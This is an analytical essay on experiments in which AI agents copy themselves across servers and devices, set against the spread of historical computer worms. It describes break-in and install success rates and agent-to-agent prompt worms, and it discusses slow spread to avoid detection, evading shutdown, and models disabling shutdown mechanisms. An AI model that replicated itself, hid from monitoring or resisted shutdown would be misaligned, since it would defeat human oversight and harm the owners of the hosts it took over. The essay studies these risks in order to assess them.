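Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in, in transferring the model and getting it to run. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's weights in only eight and got the model working in two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the software that serves the model in 26, but the model responded in only six. Opus 4.6 got a working model in 29 of the 35 runs in which it gained control. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, so the tests could hardly have revealed progress in breaking in. They do show that installing a large model on someone else's server was the hard part in 2025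 and had become fairly routine for the best model by early 2026.

Opus 4.6, however, installed a different model. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights in these tests, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest of the open-weight models. The proprietary models' success rates therefore don't measure self-replication. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of its attempts to install Qwen, but Qwen's own success rate on the same target was 19 per cent. A hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 would produce 81 copies, and one attempt by each of those would add only about 15 more. Air and colleagues present the proprietary results as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they catch up, and the results are useful for that purpose.

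### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

The open-weight models copied themselves, and their copies could do the same. On servers where Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, Air and colleagues directed the new copy at another target, then repeated the step once. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

Later copies gained full control of their targets more often than the first agent had (94 and 96 per cent of runs, against 64), but they more often failed to finish the installation. Each stage also had a different target, so the falling rate does not mean that the copies were getting worse. At a success rate of 6 per cent, a host needs about 16 attempts to make one copy, all before somebody cleans it. With only one attempt at each stage, a chain would reach its third copy about once in a thousand tries.

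The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain across rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the first agent a single prompt and then did not intervene. Three new copies were running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, when the researchers stopped the experiment. Each server held the address of the next one, so the agents did not have to search for a target.

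A chain measures the time between generations but not population growth, because each agent made only one copy. Any growth rate is therefore an extrapolation. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B kept attacking, each attempt took 54 minutes and a third of the attempts succeeded, the population would grow by a third every 54 minutes, doubling in about 2.2 hours and passing a million in under two days.

That projection holds only if failed attempts take no longer than successful ones, the success rate is the same on every server, and nobody ever removes a copy. Most importantly, each agent must have a steady supply of vulnerable servers whose addresses it already knows and which have a GPU large enough for the model. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such servers. They think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, since only a small share of servers on the internet have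 suitable GPUs. The calculation gives a value of K for the first few copies but no value of N, which may be more important for this kind of worm.

The size of the model also slows copying. The weights of the largest Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of a Slammer packet. Transferring them would take 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. In some runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, without being prompted to. The infected host then doesn't have to send the weights, but the spread depends on a central source that could stop providing them.

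### Fifteen television boxes at 0.39 tokens per second

The need for large GPUs would matter much less if a capable model could run on ordinary household devices. Zhou and Freeman tested this on 15 off-brand Android television boxes. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, was too large for any single box, so the researchers split it into 15 parts and connected the boxes over a network.

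The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. According to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), the boxes spent most of the time waiting, because each could start only when the one before it had finished.

Zhou and Freeman expect a future worm made of small models on such devices to double in a matter of days. Their figure is a forecast, unlike those for Code Red and Slammer, which describe real outbreaks. The speed of the boxes gives a rough idea of whether it is plausible. A group of 15 boxes produces 0.39 tokens per second, or about 33,700 a day. To double in three days, the group would have to take over 15 more boxes and could use about 6,700 tokens on each, or roughly 5,000 words of reasoning and commands.

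That leaves little room for an agent to make mistakes and correct them, so "days" looks, if anything, optimistic for these boxes. A smaller model would need fewer boxes, and a group might use the waiting time to work on several targets at once. An agent that had worked out how to infect one model of box could write a short script for the others, which would need little further reasoning. Each of these would shorten the doubling time, perhaps by a lot.

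Losing devices would lengthen it. Mirai stayed on home routers for 12 hours on average. At the same rate of loss, a group of 15 boxes would lose one about every 48 minutes, and the group would produce only about 1,100 tokens in that time. To grow at all, the group would have to replace boxes very quickly or survive restarts better than Mirai did.

### Eight devices and a model that ran elsewhere

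The boxes ran a model but did not spread it. To test spreading, Zhou and Freeman used a separate network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. By 差评's count, it succeeded in 39 of 40 installations in total, so the remaining trial reached only seven machines.

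Eight hosts allow at most three doublings, so the result is better read as a success rate than as a growth curve. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the model that directed the worm was not the one it installed. GLM-5.2 directed the worm from a separate server because it is too large for devices of this kind, and the worm installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The models on the eight machines worked but could not have continued the epidemic, and switching off that server would have stopped it.

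According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), no model that fits on a group of such devices can yet complete every step. A model needs to have at most about 30 billion parameters to fit, and to be about as capable as GLM-5.2 to complete every step. Small models have been gaining 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines many AI benchmarks. At that rate, they would reach GLM-5.2's level at the end of 2026.

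Even if the extrapolation predicts the index correctly, it may be wrong about replication, because a general score does not measure the ability to complete a long chain of steps. Palisade's results suggest that this ability can appear quite suddenly. The Claude models rose from 16 to 81 per cent between two consecutive releases in the table.

The two groups' findings also appear to conflict. In May, Air and colleagues reported that a 27-billion-parameter model broke into servers, copied itself and continued the chain. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The hosts probably explain most of the difference. Palisade's were powerful servers of the kind people normally use to run AI models, so a copying agent could follow a familiar routine. An Android device requires different software and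 more improvisation.

Guan and colleagues found that their small model kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so they gave it ready-made installation tools, and it then succeeded in 88 per cent of cases. The minimum size of a model that can replicate therefore depends partly on its tools. Somebody who built better tools for Android devices might bring the two limits together sooner than projected from the trend line.

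Small models did well at the setup step in isolation. A model with nine billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small single-board computers to Macs and gaming graphics cards. Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Older worms such as Slammer did not improve from copy to copy. If the improvement carries over to the whole process, K would rise during an outbreak, and a worm that began below the epidemic threshold might rise above it.

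### How much the test conditions matter

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions the day after they appeared. Nolan quotes him complaining that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Kurtzer wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it had not shown the result in its headline.

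The objection that the agents were instructed to copy themselves is the least damaging. The tests measured whether an agent can spread, not whether it would choose to, and every recorded worm spread because somebody had programmed it to. The objection would be a good one against anyone citing the tests as evidence that AI systems want to escape. Air and colleagues make the same distinction and note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

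The missing passwords matter more, because a network on which every machine is open cannot provide even a rough estimate of N. Zhou and Freeman call their evaluations simplified, and Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they treat the results as an upper bound for this reason. Devices with hardly any protection are common, as Mirai showed with its list of factory-set passwords, but not every device on a real network is open. The trials by Guan and colleagues have the same limitation, though their targets were somewhat harder.

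Kurtzer's point about the launching software is the strongest of the three. Mirai's operators may have been adding infections from their own servers, so it is unclear whether that worm could sustain itself. A test that starts the programs from outside and keeps the directing model on a separate machine also can't show whether the programs could sustain themselves. Zhou and Freeman do not claim otherwise, and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their title says only that models "may be capable" of it.

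This objection applies less to Palisade's chain than to Anthropic's test, because each copy in the chain ran its own model and launched the next copy. But the researchers had chosen the servers and made them vulnerable, and each copy was given the address of the next server.

### Messages that spread from agent to agent

A message can also spread among AI agents, without any program moving to a new machine, if it causes each agent that receives it to pass it on. The hosts are agents that are already running, and a new infection takes only as long as sending a message. Guan and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues' RAGworm, a piece of text that spread between AI email assistants when they retrieved old messages and forwarded them.

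Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated this kind of spread in *Agent Smith* (2024), with up to a million agents all running LLaVA-1.5. They placed one altered image in one agent's memory. In every round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its memory and asked about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The altered image made agents that carried it likely to pick it, and it reached nearly all the agents within a few dozen rounds.

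Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Only half the agents ask questions in any round, so

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is again the growth equation with disinfection, where K = β/2 and d = γ. The image therefore spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and the infected share then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the infected share settles at 75 per cent.

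Even if every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, the number of carriers can grow by at most half each round, so it doubles every 1.7 rounds at the fastest. The doubling time in hours or seconds depends on how often the agents talk. At one round per second the image would spread faster than Slammer, and at one round per day it would double every 41 hours, about as slowly as the worm built by Guan and colleagues. The simulation also made it unusually easy for the image to spread. Any agent could meet any other, and all of them ran the model the researchers had designed the image for, so N was the entire population.

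The image passed from agent to agent unchanged. In AgentWorm (2026), agents rewrote the text they passed on, and it degraded with each hop. This degradation can end an epidemic even if no agent recovers and there are plenty of hosts left to infect. Suppose the original text infects three agents on average, and each rewriting leaves it 70 per cent as infectious as before. Copies in the next three generations infect 2.1, 1.5 and 1.03 agents each, and later copies infect fewer than one. The outbreak peaks in the fourth generation and dies out after about 40 infections, whether the population has a thousand agents or a million.

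## Where the comparison with capable AI agents holds and where it fails

People who use worms as a guide to AI agents usually argue that a capable agent on the open internet might spread as fast as a worm and be just as hard to remove. Their evidence is that worms infected most vulnerable machines before anyone could react, that defenders never entirely got rid of them, and that AI agents can now copy themselves on test networks. The argument depends on premises about copying speed, the number of suitable hosts, patching, strategy and power, and some of these are much weaker than others.

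### Copying speed

A Slammer packet takes 32 microseconds to send over a 100-megabit link. A 16-gigabyte AI model takes 21 minutes over the same link, about 40 million times as long. But an agent can leave its model elsewhere and copy only the text files that hold its instructions and memory. For agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work on long tasks, *Personality Self-Replicators* puts those files at about 50 kilobytes.

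| What the new host receives | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A Slammer packet | 404 bytes | 32 microseconds |
| The text files of an OpenClaw agent | About 50 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds |
| A compressed model with 1 billion parameters | 768 megabytes | 1 minute |
| A mid-sized model | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes |
| The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests | 119 gigabytes | 2.6 hours |
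| A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each | 10 terabytes | 9 days |

The factor of 40 million exaggerates the difference, because Slammer wasted nearly all its packets. On a 100-megabit link it sent 28,000 probes per second, and about one in 57,000 reached a vulnerable host, so each infection took about two seconds. An agent that has already broken into a machine has to send its model only once, so transferring the 16-gigabyte model takes about 600 times as long as a Slammer infection. If every copy continuously sent the model to new hosts, one at a time, the population would double every 21 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red.

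File size alone would therefore not stop an agent from spreading at the speed of a historical worm. In the 2026 tests, other work took longer than transferring the files. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy. In the trials by Guan and colleagues, a new copy appeared every 8.2 hours on average, although most new hosts received no model. Much of that time was spent working out how to enter and set up each machine, and a faster or more capable model could shorten it.

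Some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan, and ten terabytes of weights would fill 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considers it infeasible at present for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs too many resources.

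Very small models are quick to copy but make poor agents. Saxton installed the table's 768-megabyte model on the cheap computer that runs part of his house and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening's test of one model is weak evidence, but an agent that invents devices would struggle to break into real ones.

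An AI model can also help a worm spread without being part of it. In the scenario that Halstead and Righetti study, AI helps people develop the exploit, and the worm itself is an ordinary small program. The doubling times of past worms apply directly to such a worm, because its spread doesn't depend on running a model.

### Agents that leave their model elsewhere

*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example of how an agent could copy itself without copying its weights. A user tells her agent to copy itself to a commercial hosting service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its own text files across and starts the new instance. Both instances query the same AI company's model. This kind of spread needs no exploit and no vulnerable host, because the agent doesn't break into anything.

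It does need somebody to supply the model and the server, and either supplier can end the arrangement. The post describes several ways to do so:

- The hosting company shuts down the server.
- The AI company detects the agent's requests and refuses them.
- Banks and card companies block its payments.
- Somebody uses a security flaw in the agent's own software to disable it.

A worm usually loses its hosts one at a time, but an AI company that learns to recognise agents running on its models could cut off every copy at once. This dependence affects how the population declines more than how it grows. No worm in the historical record had this weakness, and Conficker kept spreading even after defenders had cut its authors off from it.

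The agents could switch to another company, or to an open-weight model on a server that no cautious company controls. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, shutting them down would range from simple to very difficult, depending on such choices. A copy that does no visible harm is also hard to notice, because it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. A company that blocked every long-running agent would also cut off many paying customers.

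Guan and colleagues avoided commercial suppliers. In their design, a copy on a machine without a GPU sends its requests to a captured machine that has one, or to another if that machine fails or is overloaded. Copies that cannot reach a GPU host cannot reason, so their claim that disabling any subset of the infected hosts would not stop the worm is too strong. On a network with only a few suitable GPUs, defenders could concentrate on those.

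### How many hosts an agent could use

A worm with one exploit can infect only the hosts that have one particular flaw. An agent that can use many flaws has a larger pool. Suppose it can exploit twenty flaws, each present on 1 per cent of machines, and that the flaws occur independently. The share of machines with at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18 per cent

In practice the share would be lower, because flaws cluster on neglected machines and the same machine would often count several times.

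A copy that carries its own model also needs a host that can run it. If 1 per cent of machines have a suitable GPU, only 0.18 per cent are both vulnerable and able to run the model, which is fewer than a simple worm could infect using one of the twenty flaws. The percentages are invented, but they show that a capable agent can have fewer machines to infect than a simple worm. The objection is serious because fewer machines can run more capable models.

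The reply from Guan and colleagues is that copies can share GPUs, so a camera or an office PC can take part in the epidemic. They also point out that the two types of GPU they used belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over four years. Sharing does raise the ceiling, but it slows the growth. Let each captured GPU support c new infections per day, and let g be the share of newly infected hosts that have a usable GPU. The number of captured GPUs, G, then grows according to

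dG/dt = g c G

so the growth rate is gc and the doubling time is ln 2 / (gc). If one GPU supports an infection every hour and every new host has a GPU, the population doubles in 42 minutes. If only one host in a hundred has one, it doubles in 2.9 days. An agent could improve on this by going for GPU machines first. The hosts in between would add reach, passwords and places to hide, but little speed.

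Zhou and Freeman consider another way around the shortage of GPUs, which is to run small models on groups of household devices. This would make an enormous number of hosts available, many of them barely protected, but the models would be slow and less capable.

Tricking people can also increase the number of computers open to attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, says he expects the difficulty of taking over computers to vary widely, from personal laptops to the data centres of the largest cloud companies. He argues that even if defenders gain a technical lead, attackers can still trick people into letting them in. The ILOVEYOU worm sent everyone the same message, whereas an agent could write a different one for each recipient.

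The tests can't be used to estimate the size of any of these pools, because the researchers had made every target vulnerable. An agent also doesn't get into every vulnerable host by trying again. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate for a complete attack by Guan and colleagues' worm at about 37 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance, five attempts would succeed on 90 per cent of hosts, but the worm reached only 62 per cent. The reservation system and the time limit may explain part of the shortfall, but some hosts were probably much harder than others, and retrying those adds little.

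### Patching against an attacker that changes route

Code Red could enter a machine through only one flaw, so patching that flaw kept the worm out. Guan and colleagues argue that a single patch won't keep out an agent, because the agent can look for another weakness on the same machine. Their worm could also return to a host that somebody had cleaned.

How much this weakens patching depends on how people patch. Suppose a machine starts with five exploitable flaws, and owners repair each of them on 90 per cent of machines. Against a worm that uses one flaw, 10 per cent of machines remain open. If the repairs are independent, an agent that can use all five still finds a way into

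1 − 0.9^5 = 41 per cent

of machines. But repairs are rarely independent. A computer that updates automatically tends to get all five patches, and an abandoned one gets none. If the same 10 per cent of machines miss every patch, the agent can enter only those 10 per cent, exactly like the worm. Automatic updates therefore work against changeable attackers better than the argument about alternative routes suggests.

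Patches do little about weak passwords, careless settings or stolen credentials, and the test network contained such weaknesses as well as published software flaws. Defenders have other measures for these. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that dividing networks into segments, cancelling credentials and isolating infected hosts would still break the worm's paths, as would patching. Even an agent that can think of twenty ways to attack a database server can't use them if the network blocks it from contacting the server.

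The time between a patch and an attack may be a bigger problem. Guan and colleagues, whose agent could use newly published information about flaws, warn that a worm acting on such information within days could outpace most organisations. If patching halves the number of vulnerable machines every month, 95 per cent are still vulnerable on day 2, but only 26 per cent on day 59, when WannaCry appeared. A random scanner's growth rate, K, is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, N, so an attack on day 2 would also grow almost four times as fast as one on day 59. Attacks this soon after disclosure predate AI agents, since Witty appeared within about a day of its flaw's announcement in 2004, but AI would make them more common.

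### Defenders' use of AI

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and often get them earlier. According to *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws during testing. If defenders repair such flaws before any attacker knows of them, worms cannot use them.

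Finding a flaw protects only the machines that install the fix, so a worm's spread depends on how many have done so. A published fix even helps attackers at first, because they can use it to work out what was wrong. AI should help defenders most with software that updates itself, and it will help least with old cameras and television boxes whose makers no longer issue updates. Mirai spread on such devices, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to run on them.

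Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about giving vetted defenders unrestricted access to a new model four months before its open-weight release. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected this to reduce the risk from destructive worms, but they disagreed about how much, and several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Past worms support that doubt. Slammer infected 75,000 hosts six months after the patch for it was released, and defenders with early access to a model would have only four months to find the flaws as well as write and install the patches.

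The survey compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second world. Experts expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and forecasters expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, though they don't think AI has reached the level yet because nobody has publicly released such a model without strong safeguards. The estimates come from about 20 people, so they are better evidence that the risk would rise than of how much.

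### Spreading slowly to avoid notice

Most of the measured worms spread as fast as their code and connections allowed. Slammer had no way to slow down, and network operators around the world noticed its traffic. A capable agent could choose its pace. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, points out how noticeable it would be for an agent to send 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new host. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take over two hours and fill the link, but spread over a week it would need only 1.3 megabits per second, less than many video streams.

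That answers part of the objection. A company that monitors only sudden peaks in traffic would probably miss the slow transfer, but one that adds up the data each machine sends to unfamiliar addresses could still find it. The transfer would look less suspicious on a server used for AI work, where people routinely download large models.

Going slowly also has a cost, because each copy has longer to be noticed. Suppose somebody notices any given infected host with probability h per day. A population that grows exponentially at rate K accumulates about P/K host-days of infection by the time it reaches P hosts, so the expected number of hosts noticed along the way is

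hP / K

A worm that doubles every day accumulates about 14,000 host-days of infection by the time it reaches 10,000 hosts, while one that doubles every week accumulates about 101,000. The slower worm is therefore less likely to be noticed along the way only if spreading slowly cuts each host's daily chance of being noticed by more than a factor of seven. That is plausible for a worm that would otherwise flood the network, but it may not be for one that is already quiet.

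Even an agent that spreads slowly must replace the hosts it loses. If it lasts no longer on routers than Mirai did, each copy has to make at least one new copy every 12 hours or the population dies out. Slow spread works well on machines that stay on for months and stay infected after a restart, as Conficker's hosts did.

At one doubling a week, a single copy would need 20 weeks to become a million. That is far too slow for a worm whose exploit stops working once people patch, but it could still work for an agent that can change its methods. Defenders would also have 20 weeks to discover the agent, compared with three minutes for Slammer, and if they did, they would have time to respond by hand.

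Nobody has tested any of this with AI. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden their worm, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats their trials as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert spread. The replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect would be slow because their hardware is slow, so slow spread wouldn't mean they were hiding. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* instead predicts worms that take over large numbers of machines very quickly, as some did in the 2000s. Both fast and covert outbreaks could occur, since different people would build them for different purposes. Historical doubling times are a reasonable guide to an attack meant to cause immediate damage, but a poor one to an agent trying to persist. Conficker is closer to the second case, and it has the least usable data on early growth.

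### What a population of agents could do

The people who wrote the historical worms gained little lasting power from the machines they infected. Nobody could send instructions to the machines Slammer infected. Conficker's authors had several million computers and are known to have used them for little more than spam and fake antivirus software before losing most of their control. Mirai's operators kept control for longer, but they mainly had a large number of cheap devices that could send traffic.

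The number of infected hosts is a poor guide to what a population of agents could do, and can make the population sound far more powerful than it is. If each copy of a model ran across 15 television boxes like those Zhou and Freeman bought, a million boxes would run about 67,000 copies, each producing 0.39 tokens per second. A copy would need 43 minutes to write a thousand tokens, which is too slow for most kinds of live deception or hacking. Together, the copies would produce about 26,000 tokens per second, which a small cluster of data-centre GPUs could probably match.

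A hijacked data-centre GPU could be worth far more to whoever controls it than an infected computer ever was to a worm's author. Clark cites an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a GPU able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year, some 15 times the current price. Whoever controlled a thousand such GPUs would have the equivalent of a thousand engineers for a year, if the models were that good and the owners took a year to notice. The second condition looks harder to meet, since the owners of expensive GPUs tend to monitor how busy they are.

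Agents could also make better use of ordinary hosts. A worm treats every machine alike, whereas an agent can read a machine's files, work out who owns it and decide whether to steal from the owner, impersonate them or use their access to reach more valuable systems. Tailoring an attack like this used to take skilled people a lot of time, so they did it only for valuable targets. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to remove that limit.

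*Personality Self-Replicators* lists cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam and the use of other people's computing power as the most likely harms. The post compares them to the harms of computer viruses and describes them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but it predicts that selection will make such agents harder to deal with. An agent can change by adding a line to its own files, and the versions that spread best become the most common. By contrast, only Conficker's authors could improve it, and the improvements stopped when they gave up.

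Copies would not automatically work together, either. To coordinate, they have to communicate, and defenders can observe or block those messages, as they did with botnets. Copies that act independently are harder to disrupt, but a thousand agents each running a small fraud are much less dangerous than a thousand pursuing one plan. According to a 2025 study cited by Live Science, the danger from a single agent likewise depends far more on its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools than on whether it can start another copy of itself.

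### METR's threat model: agents that buy their computers

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a different way for agents to multiply, which does not depend on breaking into other people's machines. The agents would earn money, for instance through email fraud, and spend it on computing power spread over many small sites that the authorities would find hard to locate. METR saw no decisive barrier to a large population growing in this way.

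The worm record has little to say about this scenario, because it removes the vulnerable population from the problem. The limits are economic. If an agent earns r dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, and needs S dollars to start another copy, the population can grow at a rate of

K = (r − c) / S

If an agent earns $15 a day (r), costs $10 a day to run (c) and needs $50 to start a copy, the growth rate K is 0.1 per day and the population doubles in ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 days. The threshold for growth is r = c. When r is less than c, the population shrinks as agents run out of money.

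As the population grows, r should fall, because more agents compete for the same victims or the same work. In honest work they would also compete with AI companies that have far more GPUs and no need to hide, so they would be left with crime, where a larger operation attracts more attention. Crime is hard to stop, but it may be easier to block criminals from paying for large amounts of computing, since sellers can check who their customers are. A small, scattered population might escape these checks, much as criminal hacking groups survive repeated arrests, but it would then cause about as much trouble as those groups do.

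In the 2026 experiments, agents took over computers without paying for them, which would lower c to almost nothing. The experiments did not test whether an agent can earn money, pass identity checks or keep a server running for months.

### Could anyone shut such a population down?

After Palisade published its results, Ladish said that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He argued that such an AI could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Zhou and Freeman make a milder claim, that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

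O'Reilly accepts that Palisade's test was probably the first of its kind, but compares many of its target environments to "soft jelly". He expects much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Watkins sees the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps, and worries more about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

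O'Reilly's objection is convincing for well-run companies, but a population of copies needs only enough badly run networks to replace its losses. Conficker lasted for years on computers whose owners did nothing, long after careful organisations had dealt with it. Ladish's claim goes beyond Palisade's evidence, because a chain of three copies on servers the researchers had prepared cannot show that thousands of copies would survive once people were looking for them.

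The two sides also define success differently. Defenders failed to remove every copy of Code Red or Conficker, so if that is what shutting down a population means, Ladish's prediction would describe a familiar situation. They did rather well with Conficker if the goal is to prevent serious harm, because the remaining copies could do little without instructions from the worm's authors.

Defenders cut Conficker's operators off from its copies but did not keep the number of copies low. Cutting off the operators may not be enough against AI agents. A leftover copy of Conficker in a forgotten office computer only kept probing its neighbours. A leftover agent with a working model could still choose targets, steal credentials and look for a better host. An unfinished task would be enough to motivate this, even if the agent had no wish to survive. In *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish attributes the cases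 in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism to a strong drive to complete their tasks. Defenders would therefore have to keep the number of copies low as well as cut off their operators.
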